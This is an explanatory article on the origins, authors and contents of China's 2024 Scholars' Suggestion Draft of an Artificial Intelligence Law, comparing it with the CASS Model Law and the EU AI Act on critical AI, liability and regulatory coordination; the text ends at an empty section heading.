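# How the 2024 Scholars' Draft of China's Artificial Intelligence Law Was Written

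## Why Chinese scholars wrote their own AI law

On 16 March 2024 seven Chinese researchers published a complete, 96-article proposal for a national law on artificial intelligence. Its title, 人工智能法（学者建议稿）, means "Artificial Intelligence Law (Scholars' Suggestion Draft)". Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing, led the group. The scholars' draft has no legal force. The Chinese government had announced nine months earlier that it was preparing an AI law, but had not published a text or said which ministry would write it.

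It is fairly ordinary for law professors in China to draft a whole statute even when the government already plans to write one, because of how the country makes its laws.

### How a bill becomes law

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee, which typically meets every two months, passes most laws. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the rules for both.

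A bill normally begins as an item in a legislative plan. The Standing Committee adopts a five-year plan and a yearly one. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopts its own yearly legislative work plan, which has to fit with both of these. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, the five-year plan needs the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership, but it is only a guideline, and the Standing Committee adjusts it along the way.

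A ministry usually drafts a government bill, either alone or with a second ministry. The State Council's legislative affairs department organises the drafting of important laws on public administration, and a committee or the legal staff of the NPC can take charge of drafting broad or fundamental laws. Universities may not submit bills to the Standing Committee. The bodies that may do so include the State Council, the supreme court, the NPC's special committees, and any ten Standing Committee members acting jointly.

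The bill then normally goes through three readings. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill. At the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on its revisions and the main points at issue. At the third, the committee reports the outcome of its review. After a reading, the Standing Committee publishes the draft and takes public comments for at least 30 days, unless its leadership decides otherwise. The law passes if more than half of all Standing Committee members vote for it, and the president then signs it.

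The readings typically take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer. Its *Term Review* (2023) found that only four of 110 bills needed extra readings in the legislature that sat from 2018 to 2023. In one extreme case, the Standing Committee took up the property law seven times before the full NPC saw it, according to Wan (2026) in *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*.

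But these figures count only the time after a bill is submitted. If a submitted bill stalls for two years, the Standing Committee's leadership can end its review. No comparable rule applies to a bill that is still with the ministries, which can stay in the plans for years without outsiders seeing any of it. The AI law was at this stage in March 2024.

### Where academics come in

Experts can contribute to lawmaking at several points. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, 2018) describes the work of the NPC's legal staff of more than 200 people. When the commission assembles a five-year legislative plan, it collects ideas from Party and state organs, provincial congresses, scholars and the public. An individual who proposes a law has to argue that it is necessary and feasible, while an institution must also set out the law's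 main contents, who would draft the bill and on what schedule.

Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows the body responsible for drafting a bill to invite specialists to take part, or to have a research institution write the whole draft. Once the bill reaches the Standing Committee, scholars can speak at expert meetings or submit comments, as anyone can. According to Fan, the commission condenses those comments into an internal brief, and legislators receive the brief without the originals.

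The advantage of an unofficial draft, which has no formal standing, is timing. Scholars who publish a full text before the ministries have one can hope that the official drafters will start from it, or at least borrow its structure. If they wait for the public comment period, they have to argue, through a staff summary, against a text that ministries have already negotiated among themselves. This motive is an inference from the procedure, but it fits Zhang Linghan's statement to the state-run newspaper Global Times that the draft provides directions for China's future AI legislation.

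The same newspaper report contains the broader claim that scholars provide two or three versions of a draft before an important law passes. It gives no examples, so the claim needs checking against laws with a better-known history.

China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, is a useful test because scholars wrote for it at least twice. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team to work on the subject. The team, which included Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, produced a draft in 2005. In *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History*, an interview by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Zhou Hanhua traces the background to 2001, when Premier Zhu Rongji headed a new leading group on informatization with an expert committee attached. The effort then stalled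 for years. Webster and Zhou write in *Forum* that technology and law had changed so much by the time the government resumed it that little of the 2005 text is visible in the final statute.

The second proposal, Zhang and Ge's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019), came from a research project at Renmin University. Its more than 100 articles were expressly meant as a reference for legislators. DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020) discusses the government's own draft, released in October 2020. The Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August 2021.

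The newspaper's count is therefore correct for this law, but it is harder to find signs that Zhang and Ge's draft influenced the statute. Their draft puts businesses and government departments in separate chapters, each with a full set of rules. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021) has common rules for handling personal data and a section of special provisions for state organs. Both texts give the national cyberspace authority a coordinating role, but the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 had already given that agency a similar one, so this similarity is weak evidence of influence.

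The Civil Code of 2020 is a better comparison. Two scholars' drafts preceded it, one led by Liang Huixing and the other by Wang Liming. Zhang Hongtao's study of the networks behind them, *民法典学者建议稿信息结构及其参与者的社会网络*, argues that legislators lacked public money, so they commissioned the drafts from scholars with whom they already had strong ties, intending to merge the results into an official bill. The lead scholars then picked collaborators much like themselves. In Zhang's view, the drafts relied on Western law and neglected Chinese conditions because Western law was easier to look up.

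Academic bodies also had an official part in compiling the code. *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明* (Shen Chunyao, 2018), the explanation that accompanied the draft to the Standing Committee, lists CASS and the China Law Society among five organisations that worked on it with the legislature's staff. An official commission did not guarantee success, however. The 2005 privacy draft also began with a government request, but it came too early.

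### An AI law in the plans, and no text

The State Council (2023) released its annual legislative work plan on 6 June 2023. The attached project list, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), has two tiers of bills. The first contains 17 that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee, with the ministry or agency responsible for drafting each one. The second contains 34 that it was preparing to submit, with no drafters given. The AI law is in the second tier, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists' law.

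Early press reports missed the difference. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said a draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported more than 50 measures up for review, a number reached only by adding the two tiers together.

The legislature was less enthusiastic. Its five-year plan, published on 7 September 2023, lists 130 bills, none of which is an AI law. In NPC Observer's translation, the plan mentions AI only in a clause that lets the Standing Committee schedule legislation, where necessary, to advance the "healthy development" of AI. In April 2024, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the official draft was still not available to the public.

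The next round of plans changed little. On 8 May 2024 the Standing Committee published a plan with 39 bills for review that year and 23 in reserve. According to NPC Observer (2024), the plan mentions AI only as a topic for research. The State Council released its own plan the next day (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). It again listed the AI law among the bills in preparation, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

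Both of these plans came out after the scholars' draft. When Zhang Linghan's group published the draft, the public record contained only one relevant entry, in a list that was nine months old, and no assurance that later lists would include it.

A July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, helps explain the slow pace. Wang wanted to begin by interpreting existing law flexibly. Local governments or the State Council would then legislate for particular uses, such as connected vehicles, and short, quick statutes or amendments would deal with urgent problems. Wang also warned that pursuing safety too far could make China lose its competitive position. Geopolitechs concluded that a general AI law was at least two to three years away.

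### What the existing rules left out

China had binding AI rules in the meantime. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes three sets, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued together with other agencies. The first, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms. It lets users turn recommendations off and demand an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. The second, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis", the regulators' neutral term for the technology behind deepfakes and other synthetic media. The third, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The regulator took about three months to get from the first public draft of the Measures to the final text, whereas a statute can take the NPC several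 years.

Making rules this quickly had drawbacks. Each set of rules deals with one kind of technology, which Zou and Zhang say can produce a patchwork of overlapping instruments. The generative AI measures apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover research or companies' internal uses. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, criticized the measures for treating companies that build models the same as companies that sell services built on them, classing both as service providers. The experts in the Global Times report of June 2023 wanted a law that would cover research, development and supply chains as well as applications. Ministries also cannot rewrite the basic rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. That requires a statute, because Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves "the basic civil system", along with crimes and other matters, to the legislature.

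### The Model Law

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) wrote a rival proposal to the one from Zhang Linghan's group. In August 2023, two months after the State Council's plan, the team published its first version, the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office, led the team. CASS had worked on both the privacy law and the Civil Code, and Zou and Zhang describe it as an influential think tank that regularly takes part in lawmaking.

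The Model Law regulates AI mainly through a negative list. A company needs a government permit before it develops or provides an AI product on the list, but only has to file a registration for other products. A permit applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen as the main person in charge, and must have systems for quality control, data security, ethics review and emergencies. The regulator has ten working days for a preliminary check and then 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten days. Because developing a listed product requires a permit, control starts earlier than under the generative AI measures, which don't cover research.

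A new National AI Office would write the list and keep it up to date. The drafters wanted to avoid having several agencies claim authority over the same subject, which Chinese commentators call "nine dragons governing water". Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubted that a new office would be enough. The privacy law had given the cyberspace regulator a coordinating role, but supervision remained split among that regulator, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. Shi thought that the office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, and that existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs.

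Shi also raised the problem that version 1.0 does not contain the negative list itself. It has only broad grounds for drawing one up, such as a product's importance to the economy and the harm that could follow if someone attacked or misused it. The law would be light if the list were short and heavy if it were long or vague, and nobody could tell from the text which to expect.

The team had planned a revision from the start. Version 2.0 appeared on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted with Tsinghua and other universities. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) keeps the negative list, permits and registration, according to its published summary. Akin Gump noted that it distinguishes permits from registration more clearly, which was meant to spare companies excessive compliance burdens. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI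 model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports new material on open-source AI, the handling of training data and intellectual property in AI output. Chen had criticised version 1.0 for making no separate provision for open-source models.

In the months between the two versions, the European Union nearly finished its own AI law. The European Parliament approved the EU AI Act on 13 March 2024, and Zhang Linghan's group released its draft three days later. Chinese officials looking for a model then had a European law close to adoption and two complete Chinese proposals.

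## The drafting group and the release of March 2024

The title page of the scholars' draft, in its English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), lists seven people as the "Drafting Expert Group" (起草专家组) and gives each person's rank and employer. Three were full professors and three were associate professors. The seventh, Cheng Ying, was a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry.

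### The seven authors

Two months after the release, six of the seven wrote short essays for a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in Beihang University's social science journal. The bylines add their departments and institutes. Xu Xiaoben did not contribute, so these two lists give only Xu's rank and university.

| Member | Post in spring 2024 |
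|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) | Professor, Institute for Data Rule of Law, CUPL, Beijing |
| Yang Jianjun (杨建军) | Professor, School of Rule of Law and Institute of Digital Law, Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Xi'an |
| Cheng Ying (程莹) | Senior engineer, Policy and Economics Research Institute, CAICT, Beijing |
| Zhao Jingwu (赵精武) | Associate professor, Law School, Beihang University, Beijing |
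| Han Xuzhi (韩旭至) | Associate professor and deputy head of the Digital Rule of Law Institute, East China University of Political Science and Law, Shanghai |
| Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) | Professor, Institute of Science and Technology Law, Southwest University of Political Science and Law, Chongqing |
| Xu Xiaoben (徐小奔) | Associate professor, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, Wuhan |

Zhang Linghan was the best known of them outside China. Zhang specializes in internet law and the governance of algorithms and, according to Global Times, was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the Secretary-General. Geopolitechs' *Professor Zhang Linghan*, a short introduction to one of Zhang's later articles, credits Zhang with active contributions to China's consultations on AI regulation and mentions a place on *Time* magazine's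 2024 list of influential people in AI. The writer is a self-described close friend, which makes the praise less reliable, but the claim about the consultations is specific enough to be useful.

The UN seat probably affected how Zhang presented the draft, though it did not make the draft a government document. In the Beihang symposium, Zhang wrote that the draft's people-centred approach was consistent with the UN's aim of "Governing AI for Humanity" and with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had issued in October 2023.

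Zheng Zhifeng had been writing about the structure of an AI law before the draft came out. The journal *数字法治* (Digital Rule of Law) published Zheng's 21-page article on the basic categories of AI legislation in its last issue of 2023. Less information is available about the earlier work of Yang, Han, Zhao and Xu, but Yang and Han, like Zhang and Zheng, belonged to research institutes for data, digital or technology law.

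They also published in journals run by one another's universities. Zhang's essay *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?") appeared in the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Yang's employer. The symposium ran in a journal of Beihang, Zhao's university. The field was small, and Zhou Hui, who led the competing Model Law team, also wrote for the symposium.

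Zhang Hongtao complained that the leaders of the scholars' drafts of the Civil Code picked collaborators much like themselves. The AI group fits that description fairly well. Nobody on the list came from an AI company or a university computer science department. Everyone except Cheng was a law academic, and Cheng worked in CAICT's policy institute rather than in a laboratory.

### Six universities and an academy

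Accounts disagree about how many institutions wrote the draft. Global Times counted "seven universities and research institutions". Zheng, in the Beihang symposium, credited "7校" (seven schools), including CUPL. *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), an entry in the law firm Akin's tracker of AI rules, credits seven law schools "with support from other universities". *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, credits six universities and an academy.

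The title page lists seven people from seven institutions, all universities except CAICT, so MLex was right. The Global Times figure is also correct, though vague. Zheng presumably used "schools" loosely, since a member of the group would have known where Cheng worked.

Akin's account is wrong about the seven law schools, and the title page does not list the other universities that supposedly helped. More universities may have helped with the conference where the group presented the draft, or commented on the text, but Akin does not name them and nobody else mentions them.

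One of the seven authors worked for CAICT, a body under a ministry with a large stake in how China regulates AI. The draft would have been a purely academic exercise if all seven had come from law schools.

### How official was the project?

MLex made the strongest claim of government involvement, reporting on 28 March 2024 that the experts had produced the proposal "at the instigation of the government". It did not say in that report which ministry or official had asked, or when. Global Times, Akin and Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China all covered the release that spring without mentioning a government request.

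Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, take nearly the opposite view, describing both the scholars' draft and the Model Law as "bottom-up initiatives from experts and scholars". They were reasonably well placed to know, since one of the five works at the National Information Center, a state body in Beijing, and the others include law academics in Guangzhou and Shanghai. However, their phrase is a general description of the two projects, and they do not explain how Zhang's group began.

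MLex's word "instigation" could mean a formal commission, which Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows. But the State Council's 2023 plan had named no ministry for the AI law, so there was no publicly known body to give one. The word could also mean that an official informally encouraged Zhang or a colleague to write something, or simply that the scholars were responding to the plan. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024), a chapter in a yearbook for entertainment lawyers, describes the drafts as a response to the State Council. It says that the State Council proposed an AI law in June 2023 and that "in response" two groups of "policy-oriented academics" released competing drafts.

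A formal commission looks the least likely of these. Informal encouragement would fit everything else on record, including the description by Wang and colleagues, because scholars can follow an official's suggestion to write a draft and still decide its contents themselves. But one unsourced sentence in a news summary is not enough to establish that any official encouraged them.

There is better evidence that the authors had connections in government. Global Times reported that all of them had taken part in lawmaking before. It did not say which laws or in what role, so they could have done anything from drafting a bill to attending one expert meeting. The remark in Geopolitechs about regulatory consultations supports this claim for Zhang, but the newspaper's report is the only evidence for the other six.

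Cheng's job is the draft's strongest link to the government. CAICT, as a ministry's research academy, does policy work that the ministry can use, and Cheng's superiors almost certainly knew about a project that named CAICT on its title page. At the Beihang symposium, Cheng called AI legislation a major decision of the Party's central leadership (党中央的重大决策部署). The remark shows how Cheng regarded the subject, but not that the leadership or the industry ministry wanted this particular text or approved its contents.

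The drafters claimed no official status. They called the text a "scholars' suggestion draft" (学者建议稿), a label that Chinese academics had already used for their Civil Code proposals. Akin reported that the group had issued it for the public and the legislature to consider. McLellan and colleagues thought that both AI drafts served more as "conceptual models to aid discussion", but expected the government to consult such experts when it wrote its own law. On the available evidence, the drafters were well-connected academics who had no known mandate and hoped that officials would use their work.

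### Money, meetings and a start date

The draft's title page lists no funder or research project. By contrast, the first version of the Model Law opens with the name of a "Major National Condition Research Project" at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the 2019 privacy draft from Renmin University also came out of a declared research project. Perhaps Zhang's group had no dedicated money. Its seven members had salaried posts and could have written the 96 articles without a grant.

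The Beihang symposium acknowledges National Social Science Fund grant 23XFX001. That acknowledgement covers a journal article that appeared after the draft and includes an essay by the leader of the rival team, so it is not evidence that the grant funded the draft.

The group did not publish a start date either. If McLellan and colleagues are right that the draft was a response to the State Council's plan, the work took at most nine months, from June 2023 to March 2024, but this is only an inference from their wording. Members such as Zheng were working on the general subject in 2023 anyway, and it would be hard to say when they moved from researching AI legislation to drafting a law.

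There are no public minutes, meeting records or lists of outside reviewers for the Scholars' Draft. Zhang's group released a complete text, but not any earlier versions or an account of its members' disagreements. The Model Law team also published more of its drafting history. Besides versions 1.0 and 2.0, Wang and colleagues list a version 1.1 from 7 September 2023, so readers can compare the texts and see what the drafters changed.

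In its introductory note to the English edition, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University describes the text as a preliminary draft that "has circulated among legal scholars". This might mean that colleagues saw it before the release. But the translators worked from the public posting of 16 March, and the note may refer only to circulation after that date.

It is also unknown who wrote which articles. The members tended to speak and write about different topics. In the symposium, Han discussed which activities the law should cover, Zheng discussed its relation to rules for particular uses such as self-driving cars, and Yang discussed safety. These differences may reflect who drafted what, but they could equally reflect the members' usual specialities or an editor's wish to avoid six essays on the same topic.

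On consultation with companies there is a bit more, all of it from Cheng. Cheng's symposium essay refers several times to survey findings (调研) and to complaints that companies commonly made:

- Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, because good Chinese datasets were slow to appear.
- The Chinese data came mainly from local government portals and major news sites. Copyright kept out commercial data and sources such as CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers.
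- Companies found it hard to tell where a safety assessment of a model ended and an ethics review began, and they saw the two as partly duplicating each other.
- Smaller AI companies generally knew little about the rules that already applied to them.

The first two complaints match Article 24 of the draft, which would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment under certain conditions. So it is plausible that companies' views reached the drafting group through CAICT. But Cheng does not connect the survey to the draft, or say who carried it out, when, or how many companies took part. The essay is also dated after the release, and it can't establish that the group consulted anyone while writing.

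### The release

The group presented the draft in Beijing on Saturday 16 March 2024. AI Safety in China reported that this happened "during a conference". The best clue to the conference's name is a footnote by Wang and colleagues, which cites a release notice from that day on a Chinese legal website and lists the notice's author as "AI Governance Forum". Forums do not usually write notices, so this is probably the name of the conference, but it could be a group that organised it or a series it belonged to.

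Accounts of the day omit the hosts, the programme and the list of speakers. Global Times quoted four of the authors, who seem to have been speaking to its reporter. It is not known whether they also gave speeches or whether any officials attended. Knowing whether officials were there would help to settle the argument about the government's role.

Han's institute in Shanghai posted the full text the same day on its official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform. Han was the institute's deputy head, which probably explains the choice.

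Zhang told Global Times that the draft could respond to security risks, guide the "healthy, orderly and benevolent" development of China's AI industry, and show other countries what China had to offer on AI governance. Zhang was a member of a UN panel and was speaking soon after the European vote, which makes the last aim easy to understand.

Speaking about industry, Zhao said the draft dealt with practical problems in data, computing power and algorithms, and would use policy incentives to draw insurance companies into covering AI risks. Zhao also pointed to its digital literacy measures, reasoning that better-informed users would cause or suffer fewer security problems. Both the insurance and digital literacy measures are fairly soft. The insurance article, for example, has the state "encourage" developers and providers to buy suitable policies but does not require them to.

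Cheng had the most to say, nearly all of it about Europe. Cheng said the EU sorted AI into four levels of risk, banned some uses outright and listed eight areas of high-risk use. The Chinese proposal would regulate only "key" AI (called critical AI in this reference) and keep that category narrow. Cheng accused the EU of departing from industrial practice in favour of comprehensive and strict regulation. Cheng argued that the EU hoped to gain leverage in later negotiations by legislating first and spreading its rules through the "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adopt European standards to keep access to the European market. Cheng also expected the EU to struggle to implement its law because some member states wanted to protect their own AI industries.

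Some of these claims oversold the draft. Its articles on fairness, transparency and users' right to information apply to developers or providers generally, not only to those of critical AI, who have extra duties. Cheng also claimed that the EU law failed to address issues such as the use of data, but Zheng wrote two months later that it had explicit provisions on data and data governance, including the compliance of training data. By then even Cheng was milder, noting in the symposium that most of the EU law's obligations fell only on high-risk systems and saying that China could learn from its concessions to small companies.

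Xu said foreign companies were welcome to develop and provide AI in China, and that the draft would add no obligations for them beyond the existing laws on foreign investment. This was a promise of equal treatment inside the country, but under Article 2 the law would also apply to AI activities abroad that might affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there. A foreign company could therefore be subject to the law without opening an office in China.

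## How the authors explained their choices

Government bills in China normally reach the legislature with a written explanation of their main provisions, and the Model Law team published one with version 1.0. Zhang Linghan's group does not seem to have published one, since Wang and colleagues cite an explanation for the Model Law but none for the scholars' draft. The best substitutes are the Beihang symposium and Zhang's article on what kind of AI law China needs.

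Neither is a commentary on the draft. Of the six drafters in the symposium, only Zhang and Zheng mention the scholars' draft by name. The other four discuss what an AI law should contain, so readers have to find the corresponding articles themselves. Even a close match does not show who drafted an article, because Yang's and Zheng's essays list the same nine special uses of AI in the same order.

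### The nine chapters

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents | Relevant essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–13 | Aims, territorial reach, principles | Yang, Han |
| 2. Development and promotion | 14–31 | Computing power, algorithms, data, insurance, tax credits | Zhang, Cheng, Zhao |
| 3. Users' rights | 32–40 | Explanations, refusal of automated decisions, privacy, ownership of AI output | Zhang |
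| 4. Duties of developers and providers | 41–57 | Risk assessment, labelling, extra duties for critical AI | Zhang, Yang |
| 5. Supervision | 58–68 | Regulators, risk grading, trial schemes | Zhang, Cheng |
| 6. Special uses | 69–77 | Nine uses, from government decisions to general AI | Zheng, Yang |
| 7. International cooperation | 78–81 | Global rules, countermeasures, foreign aid | Yang, briefly |
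| 8. Legal liability | 82–93 | Fines, damages, leniency for compliant companies | Zhang, Cheng |
| 9. Supplementary provisions | 94–96 | Definitions and exclusions | Han |

Chapter 2 is the longest, with 18 articles, compared with eight on critical AI. Most of its articles commit the state to support or encourage something and require little of companies.

### Development first

Zhang's article argues that the law should aim to promote development and take the form of "general provisions" (总则式). The term comes from the opening part of a Chinese legal code, which sets out the common rules and leaves the details to later parts. Zhang wanted the same approach for AI because the technology's future was uncertain.

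In the symposium, Zhang argued more bluntly that the law should lighten the duties of companies that provide AI and leave some room for mistakes, because China was a "leading chaser", ahead of most countries but still behind the front-runner. Zhang also quoted Premier Li Qiang's line that a failure to develop is the greatest insecurity.

Zhao and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Beihang, made the economic case for Chapter 2 in their essay. They thought the market should lead innovation and the government should step in where the market failed to supply algorithms, computing power or data. For example, a company without serious rivals has little reason to innovate, and early entrants may block newcomers from resources that ought to be public.

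Articles 15 to 22 fit this argument fairly well. They provide for public computing platforms, a catalogue of recommended algorithms and pools of government data. But Article 16 also contains a strong power of intervention that none of the essays defends. If a computing centre runs into "significant risks", or its operator can no longer run it, the AI regulator of a provincial or higher government may put another operator in charge.

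The essays match the draft most closely on training data. In a note, Cheng proposed that training on copyrighted works should count as fair use if the use is transformative, does not interfere with normal use of the work and does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The work's author would keep the right to be named. Article 24 sets nearly the same conditions and requires the developer to mark the data source conspicuously. Neither Cheng nor the article explains how to do this for a dataset of millions of documents.

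Cheng pointed out that American courts leaned towards treating training as fair use and that Japan had freed training data from copyright limits. The argument was as much about competition as copyright, since Chinese models would be at a disadvantage if foreign developers could use material that Chinese developers could not.

### What the law covers

Han's essay corresponds to the definitions and exclusions in Articles 94 and 95. Han worried that a loose definition of AI would cover ordinary automation, and proposed one with three elements: a general or specialised purpose, the simulation of intelligent human behaviour by computer, and a use such as prediction or content generation. Article 94 combines the same elements.

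Han also wanted the law to cover development, provision and use, whereas the EU AI Act is tied to placing a system on the market or putting it into service. To keep this wide scope manageable, Han proposed four exclusions:

- **Scientific research.** University laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties.
- **Free, open-source provision.** Someone who gives a model away can hardly control what others do with it.
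- **Personal and family use.** The privacy law already has a similar exception.
- **Military AI.** The armed forces cannot report to civilian regulators.

Article 95 contains all four and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission, but it omits Han's test for separating research from development. Han would have regulated development only when the resulting product or service was meant for third parties or the public. The article just exempts "AI scientific research activities". A company could train a model for a year before deciding whether to sell it, and claim that it was doing research all along.

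Zheng's essay covers the nine special uses in Articles 69 to 77: government decisions, courts, news, medicine, social media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving vehicles, social credit and general AI. Zheng argued that an AI law should state the settled rules, leave gaps where there was no consensus, and let later laws fill them, so each use gets one short article. Officials, judges and doctors may use AI decisions only as a reference. Self-driving vehicles need the appropriate licences, but Article 75 does not settle who pays after a crash, which Zheng had named as the main legal problem with these vehicles.

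Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), who were not part of the drafting group, also recommend one general statute with separate rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI Legislation: EU Experience and China's Path").

### Where the essays and the draft differ

The clearest disagreement is over biometrics and social scoring. Yang wrote that the law should ban certain evaluations of people based on their faces, fingerprints or other biometric data. Yang also wanted it to prevent the use of systems that score people socially or detect their emotions at work, in daily life or in education. Yang included deepfakes as well, without separating harmful ones from the rest.

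The draft is much more permissive. Article 74 allows biometric processing for a specific purpose if there is sufficient need, with preference given to other methods where they would work as well. Article 76 allows social credit scoring that aims to improve credit quality and risk management, as long as it does not infringe people's equal access to public services or their other rights. Article 48 would require labels on deepfakes, and no article deals specifically with emotion detection.

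Yang's position is closer to the EU's. As Xu and Zhang Limei explain, the EU AI Act bans social scoring and restricts real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. Yang recommended that Chinese legislators study the EU's biometric rules. Yang may have wanted bans in the draft but met disagreement from the others, or may have come to this view after the release.

Zhang also describes the compliance exemption more broadly than the draft does, writing that developers, providers and users who comply could be exempt from both administrative and criminal liability. Under Article 93, all three can receive lighter administrative penalties or none, but only developers and providers can receive similar leniency for crimes. To qualify for leniency on administrative penalties, a company must have an effective compliance system, cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem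 and accept punishment. In criminal cases, it must have such a system and admit guilt. Leniency is optional in both cases, even when the company meets the conditions.

Cheng wanted easier filing procedures and fewer registration items for small companies, which might otherwise lose out to large ones that could afford the paperwork. The draft promises small companies access to public computing power and data, and it requires regulators to consider a company's size when they set a fine. But it does not reduce small companies' filing duties.

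### When a foundation model becomes critical AI

The draft concentrates regulation on a few systems, mainly through the category of critical AI. Article 50 covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use. A foundation model is a large general system on which other products can run. Other laws and regulations can add more cases. Zhang argued that putting heavier duties on critical AI would lighten the burden on everyone else.

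Article 42 requires every developer and provider within the law's scope to assess their AI for bias, security risks and effects on the public before launch, and to keep the report for at least three years, so the relief for ordinary AI is limited.

Regulators later decide that the model is critical AI and notify the company. Under Article 53, the company has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. The regulator then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. The article does not require the company to suspend its service while it waits. Under the Model Law, by contrast, permits come before development. Wang and colleagues see the later timing in the scholars' draft as a way to reduce the burden on new projects, although Article 49 keeps any licence requirements in other laws.

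The company must now set up a security management body and publish contact details for the person in charge. At least once a year, it must assess the model's security risks, either itself or through an outside organisation, fix any problems and report to the regulator. It also needs an emergency plan. The regulator can carry out random inspections and, if necessary, commission an outside audit.

Suppose the model gives a customer faulty advice and the customer loses RMB 1 million. For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes the provider liable if it failed to meet its legal duties. The customer would probably have to prove that failure without access to the company's records. Because this model is critical AI, the company must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault, so the yearly assessments are useful evidence in its defence. The customer would presumably still have to show that the advice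 caused the loss.

Wang and colleagues say that this presumption of fault falls on developers, but Article 85 puts it on providers. The difference would matter if the customer had used another company's app built on the model, but not if one company were both developer and provider. When unlawful use harms others, Article 90 makes the businesses or users further down the chain liable. The foundation model's provider shares that liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. Cheng had argued for dividing liability along the supply chain because service providers often have little control over the underlying technology.

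Finally, if an inspector found that the company had skipped its yearly assessment, the regulator would issue a warning, confiscate any illegal income and order the company to correct the violation under Article 82. If the company refused, the regulator could fine it up to RMB 1 million. For a serious violation, the ceiling is RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. With a turnover of RMB 2 billion, 5% would be RMB 100 million, but the article does not specify which ceiling applies. The regulator could also fine the managers directly responsible up to RMB 1 million each and bar them from senior posts for a time.

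The drafting group took these amounts from Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in keeping with Zhang's advice to learn from China's earlier internet legislation.

### One regulator or several

Article 59 leaves AI to existing ministries and agencies, each within its own field. Article 58 adds a national coordination mechanism to guide strategy and help develop common standards. The Model Law would instead create a single AI authority.

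Xu and Zhang Limei also criticize the existing arrangement. They list five national bodies that already regulate parts of AI, including the cyberspace, industry and science authorities, and argue that such bodies compete for power over attractive subjects and pass difficult ones to each other. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) likewise reports that the agencies often pursue different agendas. Xu and Zhang Limei recommend a national authority to coordinate the work, with specialist regulators writing the rules for each field.

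Cheng partly defended the draft's approach, arguing that general-purpose models affect too many fields to fit within any one regulator's powers. Cheng concluded that central coordination is necessary and that the law should leave room for later institutional reform. Mingli Shi criticised the Model Law on the grounds that a new office would achieve little unless existing agencies gave up some of their powers, which also supports the drafters' case.

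But coordination requires deciding who does what, and Article 58 does not name the body that would run the mechanism or provide a way to resolve disputes between ministries. The company in Shanghai would know which platform to register on but could not tell from the draft which ministry would examine its filing.

### The missing threshold

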